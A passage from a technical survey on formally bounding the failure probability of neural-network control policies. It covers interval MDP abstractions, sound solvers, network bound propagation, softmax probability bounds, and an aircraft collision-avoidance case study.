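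Someone has to plant such a trigger deliberately, so the result matters most for policies from an untrusted source. For an ordinary trained policy, it is reasonable to add a margin for rounding error. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

### States outside the grid

A grid of regions covers a bounded area, but Gaussian noise can carry the system out of it, so the model has to account for the probability of leaving. In the earlier example, a point on a line moves by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.1, and the regions cover the safe set from −1 to 1. From 0.95, the point leaves on the right in the next step with probability 0.31. If the program that builds the model dropped such transitions and rescaled the others to sum to 1, the finite model could never leave the safe set, and the bound on failure would be 0.

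Gracia and Lahijanian avoid this by assigning everything outside the safe regions to one extra region, which counts as unsafe and which the finite model never leaves. They also account for extreme noise. In one example, they divide the noise values up to seven standard deviations into small cells and put all larger values into one last cell, so that no probability is left out.

Bacci and Parker start from the initial regions and create new ones as the system reaches them, rather than using a fixed grid. To keep the model small, they sometimes replace a new region with an older one, but only if the older region contains it completely. If the two only partly overlapped, some next states would have no region.

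### Errors in the solver

With an unbounded horizon, value iteration that stops too early returns a value that is too low, as it does on the 21-state chain. Such a value is still a valid lower bound on the probability of success, but it can't be used as an upper bound on the probability of failure.

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that both PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl use an unsound stopping rule of this kind on interval models, but that it usually works well in practice. With discounted rewards, each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the discount factor, which yields a valid stopping rule (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). Failure probabilities are not discounted, so that rule does not apply to them.

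Meggendorfer and colleagues extend interval iteration to many kinds of ambiguity sets. Their main algorithm assumes that all distributions in an ambiguity set give positive probability to the same next regions. For intervals, this is the stability condition in the previous section.

In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) take the result of value iteration on an ordinary MDP, guess a slightly higher value for every state, and apply one more round to the guesses. If no guess rises, they are all upper bounds, because each round preserves order and so values that start from 0 can never overtake guesses that a round does not raise. In their example, value iteration first stopped at 0.42, although the true value is 0.5. The guess of 0.47 rose to 0.476, so they rejected it and resumed value iteration from below. A later guess of 0.524 fell to 0.519 and no other guess rose,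 which proved that the true value was at most 0.524.

Bahmani and colleagues multiply the upper values by a factor below 1, which can push them below the true probability. For example, if a state reaches the target with probability 0.25 at each step, stays where it is with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches the target, the true probability of reaching the target is 0.5. With a factor of 0.99, six rounds give a range of about 0.492 to 0.498, which excludes the true value. The factor therefore has to be close enough to 1 for the required precision, or the result needs an extra margin.

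Solvers also introduce rounding errors. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested a small model in which the probability of reaching a target is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸. PRISM in its default setting wrongly reported that the probability was at most 1/2, and Storm and a third model checker, mcsta, also gave wrong answers, even with algorithms that are sound in exact arithmetic. An error of 10⁻¹⁸ doesn't matter in practice, but rounding errors can build up over many iterations. When mcsta ran value iteration on 44 benchmark problems until the rounded values stopped changing, 9 results were off by more than the requested precision.

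Hartmanns' remedy is to round every operation on lower values down and every operation on upper values up, which modern processors can do with almost no slowdown. In an interval MDP, the probability left over after every region has received its lower bound must also be rounded in the safe direction, which is up when the solver is maximizing.

Programming mistakes are the remaining source of error. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) reports that mcsta's version of interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs. The paper presents an implementation whose formal correctness proof covers floating-point rounding. The implementation handles ordinary MDPs, so the proof does not cover the step where an interval MDP solver sorts the regions and distributes the remaining probability among them.

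## Bounding a network's actions over a region

An interval such as [0.70, 0.80] for the probability of braking must hold at every state in a region, so its limits must be computed from the network's weights rather than estimated from samples. How tight they are depends on the shape of the region and on how the calculation handles the ReLUs.

### The shape of a region

A box lets each state variable range over its own interval, independently of the others. Storing a box with n variables takes 2n numbers, and cutting it at one value of one variable produces two smaller boxes. Bacci and Parker use boxes in their 2020 work on faulty actuators. New boxes often overlap old ones there, and comparing every pair would take too long, so they keep the boxes in an R*-tree, an index that groups neighbouring boxes. A search can then skip the groups that lie elsewhere, and the network analysis only has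 to cover areas that no earlier box covered.

A box cannot express a relation between two variables. Suppose the gap in the cruise control problem is 5 to 6 metres and the follower is closing it at 1 to 2 metres per second. If the speeds stay constant, the gap one second later is 3 to 5 metres. It can be 3 metres only if the closing speed is 2 metres per second, yet the smallest box around the new states also contains a gap of 3 metres with a closing speed of 1 metre per second. Half the area of this box is unreachable.

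An octagon also limits the sum and difference of each pair of variables. In the example, the new gap plus the closing speed equals the old gap, so the sum lies between 5 and 6. Adding these two limits removes all the unreachable states. An octagon takes more numbers to describe than a box, up to 2n² per region for n variables. With four state variables, a box has 8 limits and an octagon has up to 32. With ten, a box has 20 and an octagon has up to 200.

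Both shapes are special cases of template polyhedra, which Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna introduced in 2005. A template is a fixed, finite list of directions δ, and a region is the set of states x that satisfy δ · x ≤ c(δ) for every direction on the list. Only the bounds c(δ) differ between regions. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) considered a car that has to stop behind another and chose a direction to match the slope of the border between the policy's two actions, so that fewer regions could separate them.

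Shapes more general than boxes take more work at every step. Over a box, a weighted sum is highest when each variable with a positive weight is at its upper end and each variable with a negative weight is at its lower end. Finding the maximum over a polyhedron requires solving a linear program. Cutting a polyhedron in two may leave some of its old bounds no longer touching the new pieces, and tightening them takes another linear program for each direction. Enclosing the next states also takes one optimization per direction, so with four variables an octagon needs 32 where a box needs 8. The extra work is worthwhile only if the tighter shape reduces the number of regions enough.

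### Carrying a region through a network

Abstract interpretation runs a calculation on sets instead of single values. It replaces each operation with one on sets, whose result contains every value the original could produce. The final set therefore contains every true output, and possibly some values that never occur. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the idea in 1977 for analyzing computer programs, and Gehr and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018.

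A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show how the main methods differ:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Here ReLU(s) is the larger of s and 0, and the region is the box where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1.

Interval propagation computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

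The true maximum of y is 2. To reach 4, the first neuron would need x₂ = 1 and the second would need x₂ = −1. Interval propagation computes a separate range for each neuron, without accounting for their shared dependence on x₂. In a network with several layers, this happens at every layer.

A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the inputs. Let s be the input of a ReLU and h its output, and suppose earlier calculations have shown that s lies between a and b. If a ≥ 0, then h = s throughout the region, and if b ≤ 0, then h = 0. In both cases the neuron is linear and nothing is lost. If a < 0 < b, the sign is undecided, and three linear inequalities enclose the bent graph of the ReLU:

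- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ s
- h ≤ b(s − a) / (b − a)

Together they form a triangle. Ehlers used this relaxation in 2017 in the verifier Planet, and Bacci and Parker took it over for their 2020 method. In the example, a = −2 and b = 2, so the last inequality becomes h ≤ (s + 2)/2. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound drops from 4 to 3 because the terms with x₂ cancel. Solving a linear program gives the best bound that the triangles allow. A faster version, called linear bound propagation, keeps only one line above and one line below each ReLU and substitutes them backward from the output to the inputs, as in the calculation here.

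Exact bounds require a decision about the sign of every undecided neuron. A mixed-integer linear program can express the decision with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. In the "big-M" form that Bacci uses for random policies, each ReLU becomes

- 0 ≤ h − s ≤ M · d
- 0 ≤ h ≤ M · (1 − d)

for some large number M. If d = 0, the first line forces h = s. If d = 1, the second line forces h = 0. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess and, separately, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake published encodings of this kind for neural networks in 2017. The region enters the program as a list of linear inequalities, one for each direction of the template, so a polyhedron needs no special treatment.

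M must be at least as large as the largest absolute value s can take. If it is too small, the program silently excludes real states. With M = 0.5, the maximum in the example would be 1 instead of 2, which is a false bound. A very large M is safe but slows the solver down. Interval propagation gives a good value, which here is 2.

If the solver lets d take any value between 0 and 1, the exact method gives the same upper limit on h as the triangle, because adding its two upper limits for M = 2 gives 2h − s ≤ 2, or h ≤ (s + 2)/2. The solver therefore starts from the bound of 3 and lowers it by fixing the sign of each neuron's input. If both neurons are positive, y = 2x₁. If only one is positive, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if neither is, y = 0. In all four cases, y is at most 2.

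| Method | Range for y | Work for one region |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [0, 4] | About two runs of the network |
| Triangle relaxation | [0, 3] | One linear program per bound, or a faster approximation |
| Mixed-integer program | [0, 2] | Exponential in the number of undecided neurons, in the worst case |

The policies in Bacci and Parker's 2020 experiments have three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which allows up to 2¹⁹² combinations of signs. A solver rules out most combinations without checking each one, and most signs are fixed within a small region, but the solver is not guaranteed to finish quickly.

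Bounds that are quick to compute also improve if one splits the region. Cutting the example box in half at x₂ = 0 lowers the interval bound from 4 to 3 in each half, and cutting each half again lowers it to 2.5. Branch and bound does this systematically, computing quick bounds and splitting the problem further only where they do not settle the question. It can split the region, or it can split the problem into two cases according to whether a certain neuron is positive. Bunel and colleagues showed in 2018 that several exact methods that had looked quite different were all forms of branch and bound.

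### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A tool has to prove or refute that the condition holds for every input in the set.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Both tools combine fast linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and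 colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, in which the same combination led a field of eight teams.

An entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of how much the splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bound propagation, without any branch and bound. It proved 544 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. (SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so not all of the difference comes from the algorithm.)

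Policies are small by the standards of this competition. One of its oldest benchmarks, ACAS Xu, is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. In the original experiments, verifying a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allows 116 seconds. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use its own relaxations to find tight ranges for the neurons, then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

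Building an interval MDP requires numerical bounds on the logits, whereas a competition problem has a yes-or-no answer. Bisection can produce a bound from such answers by checking whether a logit can exceed 2, then 1.5 or 2.5 depending on the result, and so on. Ten checks narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand. But the model may have tens of thousands of regions, each with several logits, so it will often take less computation to use the relaxation's bounds directly and split the regions where they are too loose.

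A wrong proof would do more harm here than a missing one. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 of these and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, had none. The counts combine false proofs and faulty counterexamples, but only false proofs could make a bound on the failure probability unsound. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

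### Policies that pick one action

A deterministic policy takes the action with the highest logit, so the question for a region is where each action wins. For a given action a, one can add a last layer to the network that outputs

g(x) = max over b ≠ a of (ℓ(b) − ℓ(a)),

where ℓ(b) is the logit of action b. This number is negative where a has the highest logit and positive where some other action does. Bacci and Parker add a layer with this property and then divide the region as follows:

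1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on g over the region, using the triangle relaxation.
2. If the upper bound is below 0, the policy takes action a throughout the region.
3. If the lower bound is above 0, the policy never takes action a there.
4. Otherwise, cut the region in half along its longest side and repeat the procedure for both halves.

This version of branch and bound must keep every piece, because the finite model requires bounds on the action everywhere. Ordinary branch and bound minimizes a function, so it can discard any piece that cannot contain the minimum.

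Suppose that the policy depends only on the gap, that the gap ranges from 3 to 10 metres, and that the logit of accelerating exceeds that of braking by the gap minus 6. For braking, g then runs from −3 to 4, so these bounds don't determine whether the policy brakes. The first cut is at 6.5 metres. In the upper half, g is at least 0.5, so the policy never brakes there. In the lower half, g runs from −3 to 0.5, so a second cut is needed, at 4.75 metres. Below 4.75 metres the policy always brakes, but the piece from 4.75 to 6.5 metres is still undecided. Each further cut halves the undecided piece, which is less than a centimetre long after ten cuts.

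The open piece never disappears, because g is exactly 0 at a gap of 6 metres, so the algorithm needs a limit on how small the pieces may get. Bacci and Parker mention such a limit in their text, but their pseudocode omits it and returns only the settled pieces. Dropping the remaining open pieces would leave out states that the system can reach, making the bound unsound. The safe treatment is to give each open piece one choice for every action that the policy might still take there, and let the adversary pick.

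The border between two actions is a single point in one dimension and a surface of dimension n − 1 with n state variables, so the number of small boxes along it grows exponentially with n. If each box is a hundredth as wide as the region, a flat border crosses about a hundred boxes in two dimensions and about a million in four.

### Policies with continuous actions

Some networks output the action itself, for instance an acceleration or a steering angle. The simplest description of such a policy over a region is a range for the action. This loses the connection between action and state, which matters because a controller is supposed to react to the state. Linear bounds preserve part of that connection. They consist of two linear functions of the state, one below the policy and one above it:

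Ax + c ≤ π(x) ≤ Bx + d for every x in the region,

where π(x) is the action in state x.

Linear bound propagation produces these functions. If the output y of the small network above is the action u, the upper bound is u ≤ x₁ + 2, as already shown. For the lower bound, an undecided ReLU can be bounded from below by h ≥ α · s for any slope α between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 for both neurons gives u ≥ 0, and a slope of 1 for both gives u ≥ 2x₁. Both bounds are valid, and which one is better depends on the use. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to slopes like these, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

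Suppose the environment moves the first variable to x₁′ = x₁ − u/2. With exact limits on the action, 0 ≤ u ≤ 2, and no further information, x₁′ can be anything from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 − 0 = 1. The linear bounds give

- x₁′ ≥ x₁ − (x₁ + 2)/2 = x₁/2 − 1 ≥ −1.5
- x₁′ ≤ x₁ − 2x₁/2 = 0

The true range is −1 to 0. The linear bounds come from a relaxation that overestimates the largest action by half, yet they give a range for the next state that is only half as wide as the one from the exact limits on u. The range is narrower because the linear bounds account for the policy applying a large action where x₁ is large, so the effects of the action and x₁ on the next state partly cancel.

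Because actuators have limits, a policy's output is often clipped to [−1, 1]. Two more ReLUs can express this, since the clipped value of u is −1 + ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1), so every method described here still applies. Networks that use smooth functions such as tanh instead of ReLU also have linear bounds, because any such curve lies between two straight lines over a bounded range. The big-M encoding does not extend to them directly, because it requires a piecewise linear network.

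### Random policies and the softmax function

For a stochastic policy, the interval MDP needs bounds on the probability of each action. Softmax is not linear, so Bacci first bounds the logits with mixed-integer programs, two for each action, and then converts those bounds into bounds on the probabilities.

Let zⱼ be the logit of action j, and suppose that lⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ uⱼ throughout the region. Dividing the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(zⱼ) gives

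pⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)), with the sum over all i ≠ j.

This expression rises when zⱼ rises and falls when any other logit rises. It is therefore largest when zⱼ is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

pⱼ ≤ exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σ exp(lᵢ)).

The lower bound reverses the roles:

pⱼ ≥ exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + Σ exp(uᵢ)).

For example, if the logit for braking is between 1.8 and 2.2 and the logit for accelerating is between 0.9 and 1.1, the probability of braking is between 0.67 and 0.79.

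In the preprint of the 2022 paper by Bacci and Parker, the formula for the upper bound has 1 − lᵢ where it should have lᵢ. If two logits are 0 at every state, each action has probability 0.5, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 0.27. Bacci's thesis contains the same error.

It is probably still just an error in the text. Both documents justify the step on the grounds that the exponential function preserves order, which leads to lᵢ. A program that followed the printed formula would also have failed obviously. At a single state with logits 2 and 1, the formula and the lower bound changed in the same way both give 0.88 for each action. Two probabilities of 0.88 cannot add up to 1, so the ambiguity set would be empty. In any very small region, braking and accelerating would get nearly the same interval whatever the network computed.

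This makes a misprint likely but doesn't prove it. The theorem about interval MDPs is unaffected because it assumes correct limits on the action probabilities. The failure bounds in the experiments depend on the formula in the program, and checking the code that phate09 published in *SafeDRL* would settle the question.

Even the correct formula can give very loose bounds, because it treats the logits as if they varied independently. Suppose a policy has two actions whose logits both equal x, and x ranges from 0 to 1 over the region. Each action then has probability 0.5 at every state. But the formula combines the highest value of one logit with the lowest value of the other, so it gives each action a probability interval from 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.269 to e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

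This region's probability spread of 0.46 comes entirely from the calculation. A program that keeps halving the region until the spread is below 0.1 would produce eight regions, although the policy behaves identically in all of them.

The remedy is to bound the differences between logits, since the probabilities depend on nothing else. If zᵢ − zⱼ is at least mᵢ throughout the region for each i ≠ j, then

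pⱼ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(mᵢ)),

and upper limits on the differences give the lower bound on pⱼ in the same way. In the example the difference is x − x = 0, so both bounds are exactly 0.5. With two actions and exact limits on the difference, the result is always the true range of the probability, because pⱼ then depends on a single number.

In a mixed-integer program, this changes only the quantity to maximize, from one logit to the difference of two. For k actions, separate bounds take 2k programs and bounds on all the differences take k(k − 1). Bounding the differences therefore takes fewer programs for two actions (two instead of four), the same number for three (six), and more for four (twelve instead of eight). Linear bound propagation can treat the difference as one more linear layer at the end of the network, so shared terms cancel before the bounds are converted to numerical ranges.

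With three or more actions, the bound can still be loose. Suppose the logits are 0, x and −x, with x between −1 and 1. The first action's true probability lies between 0.245 (at x = ±1) and 0.333 (at x = 0). The bound is computed as if the differences from the first logit, x and −x, could vary independently between −1 and 1. It therefore covers impossible cases where both are −1 or both are 1, which widens the interval to [0.155, 0.576]. Splitting the region at x = 0 narrows it to [0.212, 0.422] in each half.

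## Transition intervals when the policy or the actuators are random

To turn bounds on a network's actions into transitions between regions, one must also work out where each action leads. This is simplest when the environment is deterministic and only the policy or the actuators are random. Every state then has finitely many successors, and one can build the finite model one region and one action at a time.

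### Faulty actuators

Bacci and Parker named their 2020 method for faulty actuators MOSAIC. Write E(x, a) for the state that follows x when action a succeeds. If a is "sticky" and executes twice in one time step with probability p, the next state is

- E(x, a) with probability 1 − p;
- E(E(x, a), a) with probability p.

Bacci and Parker use p = 0.2 in their experiments. Because p is the same in every state, the finite model is an ordinary MDP, with one choice for each part of a region where the network takes a single action.

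Suppose that the gap in the cruise control problem is 5 to 6 metres and the follower is closing it at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each second, the gap shrinks by the closing speed, and the closing speed then falls by 1 if the follower brakes or rises by 1 if it accelerates. The policy brakes if the gap is below 5.5 metres and accelerates otherwise. The region has two choices, each with two possible next regions:

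| Choice | Probability | New gap (m) | New closing speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below 5.5: brake once | 0.8 | 3 to 4.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Gap below 5.5: brake twice | 0.2 | 2 to 4.5 | −1 to 0 |
| Gap 5.5 or more: accelerate once | 0.8 | 3.5 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Gap 5.5 or more: accelerate twice | 0.2 | 0.5 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

If two outcomes of the same choice led to the same region, one would add their probabilities. The parts have to cover the region, but they may overlap, because an overlap only gives the adversary an extra valid choice. In his doctoral thesis, Bacci says that the parts must not overlap, or the finite model would no longer be correct, but this condition is stricter than necessary.

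The fault model is rather crude. A sticky action applies the environment function twice, so in this example the cars travel for two seconds in one step of the horizon. An action that fails to execute leaves the entire state unchanged, so even a moving car stands still for a second. Adding an action such as "coast", which the network never selects but a fault can produce, would better model an actuator that fails to respond.

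Bacci and Parker compute the next regions with interval arithmetic. They describe this as computing the successors of a box's corners, but the corners alone can miss a function's extreme values. For example, the cosine of an angle between −0.1 and 0.1 radians is about 0.995 at both ends but 1 in the middle, and the motion of a pendulum depends on such functions. Proper interval arithmetic avoids this problem by bounding each operation over the whole interval.

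### Random policies

With a random policy, the probabilities of the actions differ from state to state. Bacci and Parker therefore build the interval MDP of their 2022 paper from two separate pieces:

- The environment abstraction gives, for each region r and action a, a region Ê(r, a) that contains E(x, a) for every state x in r.
- The policy abstraction gives, for each region r and action a, a lower bound π_L(r, a) and an upper bound π_U(r, a) on the probability that the policy takes a, valid for every state in r.

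Let rⱼ be part j of region r. The interval for moving from rⱼ to a region r′ has the ends

- L(r, j, r′) = Σ π_L(rⱼ, a)
- U(r, j, r′) = Σ π_U(rⱼ, a)

where both sums run over the actions a with Ê(rⱼ, a) = r′.

The upper sum can exceed 1. Suppose a pendulum's policy pushes left with probability [0.3, 0.5], does nothing with probability [0.4, 0.6] and pushes right with probability [0.05, 0.2]. If the first two actions lead to the same region and pushing right leads to a different one, the lower and upper sums for the first region are 0.7 and 1.1. Bacci and Parker's formula for U can produce an upper bound above 1, but their definition of an interval MDP doesn't allow one, so the 1.1 has to be cut to 1. The cut loses no information, because pushing right has probability between 0.05 and 0.2, which already limits the first region's probability to between 0.8 and 0.95.

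Bacci and Parker note that one could easily add actuator faults to this model. Suppose the policy brakes with probability [0.7, 0.8] and the brake sticks with probability 0.2, causing the system to brake twice. Multiplying gives [0.56, 0.64] for braking once and [0.14, 0.16] for braking twice. Both intervals are correct, but they let the adversary combine 0.56 with 0.16, even though braking once is always exactly four times as likely as braking twice. Adding an intermediate state for "the policy has chosen to brake" preserves this ratio. The transition into that state has the interval [0.7, 0.8], the transitions out of it have the exact probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the two transitions together count as one time step.

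### Unfolding the model forward

Both of Bacci and Parker's methods build the model forward from the start regions. They divide each region into parts, compute the next region for every part and every possible action or fault, then repeat this for the new regions. They stop after k steps, or earlier along any path that reaches a region containing an unsafe state.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon. If every region has two parts and the policy has two actions, each region has up to four successors, so the seventh step alone can produce 4⁷ = 16,384 regions.

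Interval arithmetic encloses the next states in a box. For octagons and other template polyhedra, the 2022 method uses a step that Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, developed for deterministic policies. For every direction δ in the template, it solves the optimization problem

maximize δ · x′ subject to x′ = E(x, a) and x in rⱼ.

The maximum becomes the new region's limit in that direction. In the cruise control example, after braking once, the new gap plus the new closing speed equals the old gap minus 1. If the old gap is at most 6 metres, the limit in this direction is 5.

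With a deterministic policy, the problem must also include the network and constraints that the logit of a is at least as high as every other logit. Otherwise the method would carry forward states in which the policy never takes action a. Random policies do not need these constraints, because softmax gives every action a positive probability in every state.

Some environments follow different rules in different places. A bouncing ball falls freely until it reaches the ground, where it reverses direction and keeps 90% of its speed. Bacci and colleagues solve a separate problem for each rule. If the motion is nonlinear, as it is for a pole balanced on a cart, they divide the range of the relevant variables into small intervals and use interval arithmetic to bound the result for each one. They add the resulting lookup table to the optimization problem, using integer variables to select the row.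 Smaller intervals give tighter bounds but require more integer variables.

A new region sometimes lies entirely inside one that the method has already visited. For deterministic policies, this can prove safety without any time limit, because the system can never leave the safe regions if all the new regions lie inside old ones and none contains an unsafe state. Bacci considers such a proof very unlikely for random policies, since they always have some chance of taking each action. The 2022 method uses containment checks only to keep the model small, by redirecting the transition to the old region.

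The redirected model still covers the full horizon because the method works step by step, so it reached the old region no later than the new one and unfolds it for at least as many further steps as the new one needs. Redirecting loses precision, because the old region may include states more dangerous than those the system can actually be in. In one cruise control experiment by Bacci and Parker, containment checks reduced the model from 16,899 regions to 6,394 but raised the bound on the probability of failure from 0.031 to 0.078.

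### An example with two halves

Take a start region R and a policy with two actions, push and hold. Pushing leads to a region F that consists entirely of unsafe states. Holding leads to a region inside R, so a containment check redirects that transition to R itself. The network analysis gives these bounds for the two halves of R:

| Half of R | Push (to F) | Hold (back to R) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | [0.1, 0.3] | [0.7, 0.9] |
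| Right | [0.2, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.8] |

Each row is one choice in the interval MDP. With no steps left, R has the value 0. With one step left, the adversary can reach F with probability at most 0.3 from the left half and 0.6 from the right half, so V(1, R) = 0.6. With two steps left, the values are

- 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.72 from the left half;
- 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.84 from the right half.

The upper bound on the probability of failure within two steps is therefore 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The adversary reaches it by placing the system in the right half both times, at a point where the policy pushes with probability 0.6. If the adversary minimizes instead, it uses the left half and a probability of 0.1 both times, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

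### Letting the adversary choose the action

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, study deterministic policies in a random environment where each action has finitely many outcomes, with known probabilities pᵢ. They divide the whole state space into regions beforehand. For each region r, a network verifier finds the set A(r) of actions that the policy might take somewhere in r, and the adversary may use any of them at any point in r.

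The states that can follow from one outcome may overlap several regions. The adversary assigns the entire probability of that outcome to the worst of them, so the failure probability of a safe region satisfies

V(r) = max over a in A(r) of Σ pᵢ · (max over r′ in Cᵢ of V(r′)),

where Cᵢ is the set of regions that outcome i of action a can reach from r. This is a set-valued MDP, in which pᵢ is the probability of the set Cᵢ.

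Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent on slippery ground, which moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the three other directions with probability 0.1. Suppose the intended move can end in regions with failure bounds of 0.02 and 0.05, and the worst regions for the other moves have bounds of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The bound for this action is then 0.7 · 0.05 + 0.1 · (0 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.075.

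Unlike MOSAIC, this method does not connect each action to the part of the region where the policy takes it. In the cruise control example, the adversary could make the follower accelerate at a gap of 5 metres, where the policy always brakes. After the follower accelerates once, the gap could be as small as 3 metres instead of 3.5. However, the method also handles the thin strips along the border between two actions, which remain however many times the region is split.

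Letting the adversary choose any action in A(r) would be of little use for a random policy. Softmax gives every action positive probability, so A(r) would contain every action for every region r, and the adversary could always take the worst one. In the example with two halves, the adversary would push immediately, and the bound would be 1 instead of 0.84.

Choosing the worst region separately for each outcome can also combine results that no single state could produce. Suppose a point between 0 and 2 moves 3 units left or right with probability 0.5 each, and positions below −2 or above 4 are unsafe. Moving left is unsafe only from points below 1, and moving right only from points above 1. No point fails with probability above 0.5, but adding the worst cases for the two moves gives an upper bound of 1.

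*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, avoids this error for systems whose state variables are bounded integers. Two states are in the same region if they satisfy the same conditions from a list of linear conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1. A solver looks for combinations of next regions that a single state can produce under the policy, and each combination becomes a choice in the finite model. In the example, this gives the correct value of 0.5. However, each query is harder to solve because it has to include the neural network and all the outcomes at once.

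### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks that generate advice for a pilot on whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The networks are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in a large table. Replacing such a table with networks reduces the required storage by a factor of about 1,000.

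The state consists of the difference in altitude (up to 8,000 feet either way), the vertical speeds of both aircraft (up to 100 feet per second up or down), the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally (up to 40 seconds), and the previous advisory. There are nine possible advisories, and each previous advisory has its own network with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Failure means the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when the time runs out. Each step lasts one second, so every encounter ends within 40 steps.

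The other aircraft accelerates upward, accelerates downward or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability. The pilot follows the previous advisory rather than the current one, which models a short response delay. For example, after an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the pilot's aircraft accelerates upward at a third of gravity with probability 0.5, upward at half of gravity with probability 0.3, and downward with probability 0.2. Each aircraft has three possible accelerations, so each step has nine possible outcomes.

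Katz and colleagues first split the state space wherever the policy might take more than one action. Before each call to the verifier, they ran the network at the corners of the region. If the actions at the corners differed, they could split the region without calling the verifier, and they used those actions to choose the directions of the split. The method took 656 seconds for the full problem, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest regions.

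In a smaller version of the problem, where the other aircraft's vertical speed is fixed at 90 feet per second downward, the resulting bound was 1. Splitting along the borders between actions does nothing about outcomes that spread over several regions. They therefore also split regions during value iteration, whenever the failure bounds of the regions that one outcome could reach differed by more than a threshold:

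| Threshold for splitting | Regions | Time (seconds) | Bound on failure, 40 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further splitting | 340,000 | 157 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, also applied to actions | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

In the last row, they also split regions where the possible actions had different failure bounds. This quadrupled the running time for a small improvement, probably because the first round of splitting had already dealt with most of those regions. A uniform grid at the smallest region size would have needed 236 million regions.

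Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. Forty seconds before two aircraft come close, the probability of failure is at most 0.0473 if both are in level flight, and at most 0.0605 from any state. The bound is highest when both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. Katz and colleagues compared their bounds for several flight situations with simulations and with an analysis of the original lookup table. The bounds were higher but followed the same pattern. In level flight they were close to both, so most of the risk they show there seems to be real under this model. The method also exposed an error in how the policy had been generated, which the researchers say would have been easy to overlook.

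They call their pilot model conservative, but it may be too optimistic in one respect. It draws the pilot's response independently each second, so the probability of accelerating the wrong way for five seconds in a row is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. A pilot who has misunderstood an advisory might well accelerate the wrong way for longer than that. Modelling this would require another state variable to record the misunderstanding.

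## Transition intervals when the system has continuous noise

Gaussian noise can carry a system from any region to any other, so it is not enough to follow a few successors forward, as one does with a random policy. The usual approach is to cover a bounded part of the state space with a fixed grid of boxes and add one extra region for everything outside it. Suppose that the policy is deterministic, with π(x) the action in state x, and that the noise w has mean zero and is the last thing added:

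x′ = f(x, π(x)) + w.

The next state has mean m(x) = f(x, π(x)). Each region needs only one choice because its transition intervals cover every state inside it, so the finite model is an interval Markov chain.

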